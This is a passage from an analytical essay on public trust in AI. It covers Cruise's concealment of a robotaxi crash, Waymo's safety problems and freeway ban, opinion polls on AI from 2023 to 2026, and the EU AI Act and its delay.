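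Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings in January 2024. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. The briefers planned to play a full video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also gave the press an incomplete account, because its leaders were preoccupied with showing that the other driver had caused the accident.

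The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, according to PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM "Misrepresented" The Autonomous Cars' Safety*. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds: the vehicles were not safe for the public, the company had misrepresented safety information, and its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

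Cruise stopped running its cars across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and a month later it laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, according to Fortune (2024).

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a false record with intent to influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the report Cruise filed the day after the crash left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it ten days later. Cruise paid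 a $500,000 fine, and federal prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years as long as it kept to the agreement.

Cruise was resuming operations when GM stopped funding it in December 2024. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, as Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. GM did not mention the crash or the suspension.

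### Waymo's expansion and its own failures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and grew. It announced a Miami service days before GM gave up on Cruise, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on California's freeways. A year later it operated in 13 American areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and was also licensed in London. It was giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets (El Comercio, 2026, *California prohíbe los robotaxis de Waymo en sus autopistas*).

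Waymo had many failures of its own during this expansion. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the road. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update in December 2025, but most of the violations NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the update. On 9 November 2026 the agency announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It had opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* covers both). The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating the school bus problem.

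In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely.

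On 11 November the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It added a restriction to Waymo's permit, so the cars could still use other streets (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction lasts until Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then voluntarily suspended freeway rides in its other American markets.

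Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more of them on the road, while its national crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who follows the news hears about the accidents but not the miles, as Slovic's asymmetry principle would predict, and could easily conclude that the cars are getting worse.

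### Whether regulators and passengers generalised

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits but left Waymo's alone, whereas the NRC had imposed new rules on every American reactor after Three Mile Island. When the DMV acted against Waymo three years after suspending Cruise's permits, its stated reasons were all about Waymo's own cars. Cruise's conduct may have made officials quicker to intervene, but nothing in those reasons indicates it.

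This fits the experiments, in which the spread of blame disappeared when participants learned that the algorithms came from different contractors. A regulator that licenses each company separately knows from the start that their systems have different makers. The DMV had a separate file on each company, so it did not see Cruise and Waymo as sharing a reputation commons the way the nuclear operators had.

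In a YouGov survey of eight countries, 31% of Americans said they would be comfortable riding in a self-driving car and 63% said they would not. Britons were the most wary, with 73% uncomfortable, and Singapore had the largest share of comfortable respondents, at 43%, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. British respondents worried about safety and jobs, and more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to harm employment.

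Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, asked a different question in 2026 and got a more favorable answer. Its survey found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis and 18% had used one, as Scripps News reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Cox thinks well-known accidents have slowed acceptance, which gives some support to the idea that one company's failure hurts the rest. But the most direct complaint in the survey doesn't depend on the Cruise crash or any other company's failure. Among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 61% disliked the absence of a human driver.

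Riding in a robotaxi seems to improve people's opinion of driverless cars. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles* (2026), 83% of those who had tried one had a higher opinion afterwards. Some of that is self-selection, since the most nervous people never ride. Even so, it suggests that direct experience could counter the self-perpetuating distrust that Slovic described, because a visitor to San Francisco can try a robotaxi for the price of a fare, whereas people had no similar way to try a nuclear reactor.

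It is hard to tell how much the Cruise crash itself changed people's minds without a survey of the same people before and after October 2023. The ride figures show that any spread of blame was too weak to stop Waymo from growing. Some blame may still have spread, because a taxi company can grow on a small minority of willing customers. A University of Southern California survey in early 2026 found that only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had recently used a robotaxi service, and most doubted that the cars were safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Yet Waymo has more than 1,000 cars there. This is good evidence that AI can spread with acceptance alone, since a public that mostly would not ride in the cars has so far put up with them on its streets.

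### The crash or the concealment

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, once it knew about the dragging, and cited misrepresentation as one of its grounds. SiliconANGLE (2024) argued that a single accident should not have been enough for a suspension. Waymo's record gives this view some support. California let Waymo keep operating after one of its cars struck a child, and barred it only from freeways even after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

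Cruise would probably have faced some kind of suspension even if it had been honest with regulators. The first ground on the DMV's list was that Cruise's cars were unsafe, and the fact Cruise failed to mention, that its car had driven off with a woman underneath it, was the most alarming one about the crash. Waymo's construction-zone incidents in November are not a fair comparison because they injured nobody.

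Cruise's suspension would most likely have been shorter if the company had fully disclosed what happened. It recalled its cars in November 2023 to correct the software, and it could then have offered that fix as its reason to return. But the DMV also had to deal with Cruise's concealment, which a software update could not fix. The concealment also led to the criminal case and to Cruise's removal of nine senior staff in December for their part in its response to the crash.

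Cruise's heavy losses also contributed to the closure, and GM might have given up on robotaxis even without the crash. But the competition that GM complained about had a year to expand while Cruise's cars were off the road. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* described the market as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for the carmaker. It seems that the crash led to Cruise temporarily losing its permits, the concealment led to it losing its management and much of the time it needed to recover, and GM's finances also contributed to the closure.

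Hiding information from a regulator is especially damaging because regulators depend on companies for much of what they know. A crash is evidence about one piece of software, but a false report casts doubt on every other report the company has filed, including the ones that show its cars are safe. Waymo's federal recall filing in June 2026 described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway construction zones. This may be part of the reason California could confine its order to freeways, since it had a fairly good idea of where the cars were failing.

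## What surveys find about trust in AI, and how views changed from 2023 to 2026

The robotaxi surveys measured opinion of one product. The broadest study of attitudes to AI in general is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG helped fund the study, and the university team ran it independently.

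Of the respondents, 54% were wary of trusting AI, but 72% accepted its use and 66% used it regularly. At least a fifth were therefore both wary of AI and regular users of it. Part of the explanation is that people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or ethics, and technical ability is what matters to people who use it to get work done.

Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. This suggests that many users are less careful than their stated doubts imply. Relying on AI output without checking it is trust, even if the person tells pollsters otherwise, so workers who check every chatbot draft before sending it may be less common than opinion polls alone suggest.

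### Advanced and emerging economies

People in emerging economies were ahead by 18 to 23 points on every one of these measures.

| Share of people who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had training in AI | 32% | 50% |
| Report some knowledge of AI | 46% | 64% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |
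| Use AI regularly at work (employees) | 49% | 72% |

In both groups, the share of people who use AI regularly is about 20 points higher than the share who trust it, so many people use AI without trusting it, even in the countries that like it best.

The geographical divide persisted in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous. Overall, almost as many people called themselves nervous about AI as excited, and many were both. Attitudes changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. If that is right, the worsening of American opinion described below is not part of a worldwide trend.

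China and India, both classed as emerging economies, usually rank near the top of international surveys of trust in AI. One plausible reason is that more people in emerging economies have had training in AI and feel able to use it. Many Chinese and Indian adults have also seen their living standards rise alongside new technology, whereas Americans tend to associate AI with losing jobs. In China, the state promotes AI and censors the press, so people hear less criticism and may prefer not to share their doubts with pollsters.

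Sampling may account for some of the gap too. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, richer and university-educated people trust AI more. International pollsters often recruit respondents online, where poor and rural Indians are harder to reach. Country averages can't separate these explanations, but familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce trust, because Americans' opinion of AI worsened in 2026 while their use and knowledge of it grew.

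### The American polls

Gallup and Bentley University have surveyed Americans every year since 2023 on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. They have also asked whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The figures below come from Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

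| Year | More harm | Equal | More good | More harm (under 30) | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 27% | 23% |
| 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 36% | 31% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 47% | 27% |

National opinion of AI improved, held steady for a year and then returned almost exactly to where it started. Adults under 30 were ten points less negative than the country as a whole in 2023 but eight points more negative in 2026.

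People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so it is possible to work out roughly what everyone else thought. If *x* is the share of people aged 30 and over who saw more harm than good, then in 2023:

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × *x* = 40

This gives *x* = 42.5. The same calculation gives about 30 for 2025 and 37 for 2026. Older Americans were therefore still less negative in 2026 than in 2023, while young Americans were much more negative. But older people account for nearly three quarters of the national rise in negative views since 2025, because there are four times as many of them.

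Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a steeper change. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase appears to have come from people who had been undecided. The two polls surveyed different people, so they can't prove this, but it would fit the British research on GM food, in which bad news had more effect than good news only among the undecided.

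The rise had stopped by the end of September, when a second release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported figures of 53% and 34%. Well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents shortly before then apparently did little to change how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In the survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% weren't sure. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed its question slightly in between.

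The latest of these polls, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), surveyed 2,545 adults in October. In it, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

### Why one public gives 39%, 55% and 57%

Two polls taken within a few months of each other in 2026 found negative opinion of AI at 39% and 57%. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions.

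| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Middle answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Overall effect of AI | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Effect on society over 20 years | 31% | 40% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Effect on their day-to-day lives | Not offered | 55% | 34% |
| ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Not offered | 57% | 42% |
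| ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for them | Not offered | 49% | 50% |

Gallup offers a middle answer, which 52% of people chose. If that were the only difference between the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls, removing it would have to move 16 of those 52 points to "more harm" (39 + 16 = 55), 25 to "more good" (9 + 25 = 34), and 11 to "no opinion" to match Quinnipiac's result. To match the ABC result, 18 points would have to move to the negative side, 33 to the positive side, and one to people who skipped the question.

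On these assumptions, people who gave Gallup's middle answer lean towards AI when they have to choose. This is why the polls seem to rank differently depending on the measure. Gallup has the smallest negative share but the widest gap between negative and positive answers, at 30 points, compared with 21 for Quinnipiac and 15 for ABC. Pew, which also offered a middle answer, found almost the same negative share as Gallup.

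The NBC News poll asked the same 1,000 registered voters two questions about AI, so comparing the answers doesn't mean comparing different samples. While 46% viewed AI negatively, 57% said its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). More than a quarter gave neither a positive nor a negative view on the first question, but only about a tenth avoided choosing on the second.

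Poll questions also differ in whether they are about society or people's own lives, and people are gloomier about society. ABC found the share of negative answers eight points higher for society, and Pew found it nine points higher. In a Fox News poll from November 2025, half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*).

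Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, so one would expect a milder result than ABC's figure for society, and in September its 53% was slightly lower. But it was higher than the 49% who told ABC two weeks later that AI was bad for them personally. The remaining difference could be due to the wording, since Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do and ABC asked about AI now, and "harm" is a stronger word than "bad". It could also be due to the method, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and ABC's respondents answered online. It is safest to compare a poll with its own earlier rounds, provided that the pollster kept the wording the same.

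### Has opinion become hostile?

Public opinion counts as hostile if negative views lead positive ones by at least ten points and the issue is salient. In the 2026 polls, the negative lead was clearly above ten points when the question was about society or AI as a whole. It was 30 points in Gallup, 24 in Pew, 20 in the NBC poll and 15 in ABC's. Results were mixed when the question was about people's own lives, with a negative lead of 21 points in Quinnipiac's March poll, eight in Pew's and none in ABC's.

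It is harder to show that opinion changed from neutral to hostile. Three organisations have each asked a consistent question over time. The third, Napolitan News Service (2025), asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. The table gives the negative share minus the positive share, so a minus sign means more people were positive than negative.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
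|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 30 | 18 | 19 | 30 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | no poll | no poll | 6 (April) | 21 (March), 19 (September) |
| Napolitan News Service | −1 | no poll | −20 (July), −1 (December) | no poll |

Only Quinnipiac's figures moved from neutral to negative. In Gallup's surveys, people who thought AI did more harm than good outnumbered those who thought the opposite by more than two to one, even in the most favourable years. Napolitan's voters were evenly split in 2023, clearly favourable in July 2025, and evenly split again by December. Both the Gallup and Napolitan series returned to their 2023 levels.

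Quinnipiac's results may exaggerate the change because it first asked its question in April 2025, and the other two series both suggest that American opinion of AI was unusually favourable that spring and summer. If Quinnipiac had started in 2023, it might well have recorded opinion improving and then returning to its earlier level, as Gallup did.

Still, opinion in 2026 was based on more experience with AI than opinion in 2023. According to Gallup, 70% of Americans call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and the share who have used ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Many of the negative views of 2023 must have been first reactions to something people had only read about. Views formed over two years of using a product are probably harder to change, although only a survey that followed the same people could confirm this.

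One poll contradicts these findings. In July 2026 the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). The lack of a middle answer can't account for this, because the favourable share in NBC's poll would have been only 54% even if every voter who gave neither a positive nor a negative answer had chosen the positive one. A Fox News poll in April had found that 54% had an *unfavourable* view (Fox News, 2026). HarrisX also asked whether AI could save people time on repetitive tasks and whether it was the start of a new industrial revolution. If those questions came first, they may have made people more favourable towards AI. HarrisX's result deserves less weight because most other polls found the opposite, but it shows how much an average voter's answer can change.

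The polls offer much less evidence on salience, though the October ABC poll contains a hint. When asked which party they trusted to handle each of 13 issues, 49% of respondents chose neither party on AI, the highest share for any issue, ahead of corruption in government at 41%. Only 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Fox News had found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans in April, but almost everyone in that poll picked a party. This is another case where the lack of a middle answer makes opinion look firmer than it is.

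Voters who trust neither party on AI have no obvious way to vote on the issue, however strongly they feel. The clearest signs that the issue matters to voters come from ballots on data centres, where they can vote yes or no without choosing a party. American opinion of AI as a whole was negative enough in 2026 to count as hostile, but the polls can't settle whether the issue mattered enough to affect how people voted.

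### Which Americans changed their minds

Young adults' views changed the most. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In the ABC poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Pew found a similar gap of 11 points between under-30s and people over 50.

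This is the opposite of the global pattern, in which younger people trust AI more than older people do. Quinnipiac's results also depart from that pattern, showing no real difference between generations in the share who expect AI to harm their daily lives (55% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 58% of baby boomers).

Concern about jobs is the most likely reason. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, against 57% of the oldest generation. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) found that only 3% of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 had lost a job to AI themselves, though 24% knew someone affected. Young people fear future job losses, which is not unreasonable with forty years of work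 ahead of them. Their opinion could therefore change quite fast if the job market for graduates improved.

Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart. In 2024, they were about equally likely (60% and 59%) to lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the figure was 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats, and the parties had reversed positions on whether the government could regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues did not test why, but the timing fits the change of president in 2025, and Donald Trump has been close to the heads of the largest AI companies.

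In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents called AI bad for society, while Republicans were nearly evenly divided, with 47% calling it bad and 51% good. But Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey.

### Why use rises anyway

Other surveys support Morning Consult's claim that use of AI is rising, but only partly support its claim that trust is falling. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who have researched a topic with AI rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at 21%. Pew found that 59% of people lacked confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, because Democrats' growing doubts offset Republicans' growing confidence. Gallup's measure of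 trust in businesses fell by four points in 2026 but remained above its 2023 level.

People became more pessimistic about how AI would affect the world around them. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in a year, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. People can worry more about AI's effects on jobs and schools even if they find chatbots as reliable as they did a year earlier.

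For most users, the benefits of AI are private and immediate, while the harms they fear are shared. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Someone who gives up her chatbot loses that benefit without changing the labour market. Because this is true of each user, use can keep growing in a country where most people wish the technology were developing differently.

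People also feel pressure to use AI. In the 47-country study, half of employees thought they would be left behind if they did not. Some use is hardly a choice, such as reading the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 60% of Americans do.

AI's users and critics are also, to some extent, different people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 62% of workers in households earning more than $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households earning under $50,000. The richer households were also the only income group in which more people expected AI to do good than harm (52% to 41%), while the poorer ones expected harm by 60% to 26%. A national average combines these groups, which makes the public look more contradictory than it is. But income can't explain why young adults use chatbots more than their parents do and like AI less.

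Better AI may even make this worse. Between 2023 and 2026, the shares of Americans who told Gallup that AI was worse than a person at driving, giving financial advice or giving medical advice fell by five to seven percentage points, mostly because more people thought it was about as good. A worker who now believes that a machine can do her job as well as she can has more reason to fear it than when it made obvious mistakes, though AI companies often assume that people will warm to AI as it improves.

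## The EU AI Act: a law meant to create trust

The European Union has relied on law more than on better products to make people trust AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to create trust through regulation. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's most important rules by a year or more.

### From rules to trust to use

The reasoning behind the Act goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for an AI law. The Commission described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. It said citizens feared being powerless against organisations that knew far more than they did about how an algorithm reached its decisions. Its remedy was an "ecosystem of trust", in which rules would make AI systems trustworthy, so people would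 trust them and use them more.

The Commission also expected the rules to help companies directly, because a single European law would tell them what they were allowed to do and spare them a different set of rules in each country. The Act could therefore increase the use of AI even if public trust in AI stayed the same.

Both aims remain in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The law's stated purpose is to promote the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the recitals mention "the need to build trust". But *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. Officials could therefore enforce every article successfully without increasing public trust in AI.

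The Act bans a few practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. Suppliers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before anyone can buy or use them. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under lighter rules, mainly a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators added this chapter to the Commission's proposal. The trust argument depends most on the high-risk rules, because these are the rules that require evidence of safety in advance.

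### Who decides that a system is trustworthy

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the Commission's draft equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The draft banned AI with "unacceptable" risks and required any risks remaining in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral question. If recruitment software wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty, the developer may find this acceptable because human recruiters do worse, while a rejected applicant may not, and no technical test can settle their disagreement.

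Under the Act, the developer usually makes this judgement, although it has a financial interest in the answer. For many high-risk systems, it can do the check itself instead of paying an outside auditor. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic because experts judge the risks on behalf of the people who bear them.

They also argue that nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all before a product goes on sale, because it depends on how the system behaves over the years and on the institution that uses it. This objection is weaker against the final law, which requires suppliers to keep monitoring high-risk systems and report serious incidents, and lets people complain to a national authority. The objection about who judges the risks still applies in full.

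*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading of the Act. High-risk systems must carry the CE mark, which Europeans already know from toys and electrical goods. A parent buying a toy doesn't test the paint for lead, because the mark indicates that the toy meets EU rules and that regulators oversee the process. This resembles O'Neill's call for accountability that gives non-experts evidence they can use.

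The person who sees the mark is often not the person at risk. An employer buying recruitment software will see it, but a job applicant probably won't. The applicant also doesn't decide whether to use the software, so the Commission's reasoning that trust leads to use doesn't apply to her. Laux and colleagues note that the same is true of many public services, which people have to use whether or not an algorithm is involved.

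People who have no choice about whether an AI system is used on them can still object politically. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and Danish authorities used one to profile families and find vulnerable children. Both projects ended after widespread criticism. Trust matters for such systems because a government that lacks it may have to switch them off.

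### Whether people notice the safeguards

A law can only reassure people who know about it. In June 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the German government commissioned a telephone survey of 1,506 people. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, fitted a statistical model to the answers and estimated that only 23% had heard of the EU's planned rules, including 7% of those with no interest in AI. Yet 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

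Whether people had heard of the rules made almost no difference to how strongly they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, explaining 0.3% of the variation. About 70% had this fear at least to some extent. People's opinions of the rules, however, were closely linked to it. Of those who felt it most strongly, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who felt it least.

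This looks very similar to the British findings on GM food, in which people's trust in regulation followed from their view of the technology. But a single survey can't show which came first, and in 2023 no law was in force that could have reassured people. The survey also measured fear rather than trust.

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest used two survey experiments in Belgium to test more directly whether safeguards reassure people. All participants read about three government AI projects that would spot potholes, predict tax fraud and track crowds through mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security. Some then read about one or more safeguards based on the same EU ethics guidelines that influenced the Act. Depending on the version, data lawyers would supervise the projects,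 the AI's decisions would always be explainable, a civil servant would review each decision, or officials would check for discrimination.

The safeguards had little effect. Information about fairness and technical robustness may have helped slightly in the second experiment, but the result was not reliable. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers much better than the safeguards did. Those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, whichever version they read. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date of theirs with a parent's, and reading a paragraph about lawyers was unlikely to outweigh that experience.

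The experiments are a fairly weak test of the Commission's argument, because the participants read promises from the government about its own projects. A law that lets an outside authority punish companies might be more convincing, especially after a few well-publicised fines. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that such guidelines could help in the long run by preventing scandals. In their interviews, campaign groups seldom examined a project's safeguards and instead judged it by well-known failures elsewhere. If that is how people usually form their opinions, the Act could protect trust even if nobody hears of it, by making such failures rarer.

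Some information does seem to affect trust. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) varied five features of invented companies and found that transparency and benevolence affected trust most. Clear explanations from a company may persuade people more than a list of official safeguards, although real companies, unlike invented ones, have to convince people that what they say is true.

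Openness can also reduce trust. Laux and colleagues cite the annual reports to the British Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, which were supposed to reassure the public but apparently increased its mistrust of scientists. The Act's duty to disclose AI use may have a similar problem. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who admitted using AI were trusted less. If AI-written work deserves more checking, that caution is useful, but disclosure has not made people trust AI more.

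### Denmark, Romania and the link between trust and use

The best evidence for the Commission's view comes from the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Lucau and colleagues report that, in the survey's statistical model of factors associated with trust in AI, confidence in how AI is governed had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for perceived benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. Confidence in governance here covers both the adequacy of the law and the organisations that develop AI.

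Good rules creating trust could explain these figures, but so could people who like AI assuming that someone has it under control. Comparing Denmark and Romania provides a small check, because the Act applies equally in both. Romanians rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did, at 4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale. The text of the Act can't explain this difference, and the survey took place before any of the Act's rules applied.

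Denmark and Romania also had the highest and lowest use of generative AI in the EU in 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 48.4% of Danes had used it in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did, at 4.1 against 3.8. Skills probably explain the gap in use better than trust does, since 89% of Danes but only 56% of Romanians considered themselves able to use recent digital technology in daily life.

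Lucau and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the trust figures come from online panels that overrepresented educated and urban Romanians. In the Romanian sample, 62% said they used AI regularly or semi-regularly, a higher share than in the Danish sample. Romanians who never use chatbots may trust AI less. But Danish surveys over time point to the same conclusion. Private use of generative AI in Denmark rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41.

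### The postponement of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters, "This is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She said that companies first needed technical standards and guidelines on how to comply.

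Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments followed on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause, and the main dates support that reading.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
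|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

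The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives official reasons similar to Virkkunen's. The standards and the national authorities that had to supervise the rules were late, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The law also weakened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only take measures to support that understanding, and fewer AI components count as safety-related. But it gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties.

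The official reasons for the delay are credible but incomplete. A company can't prove that its software is accurate enough if nobody has defined "enough", and enforcing the rules without standards would have made the White Paper's promise of legal certainty look empty. But the EU could have held back new AI products until the standards were ready, as it did with GM crops while it prepared its rules. Instead, it postponed the AI rules and let companies keep selling.

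### Who wanted the delay

The pressure came mainly from organised interests. TRT World cites media reports that, since the Act's adoption, large American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and the US government had raised concerns. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes complaints from small firms, start-ups and industry groups that some duties were out of proportion to the risk or duplicated other laws. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that some governments worried that neither companies nor regulators were ready, and that legislators hurried the measure through before the August deadline.

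Public opinion is unlikely to have caused the delay. In the German survey of 2023, about half of respondents thought the EU's rules appropriate, and those who thought them not strict enough outnumbered those who thought them too strict by almost three to one. That survey covered only one country and took place more than two years before the delay, but two later results don't show a demand for weaker rules either. Danes have become somewhat more positive about AI, with 46% favourable in 2026 compared with 37% in 2024, while the Ipsos survey of 2026 still found Europeans among the most nervous people in the world about AI.

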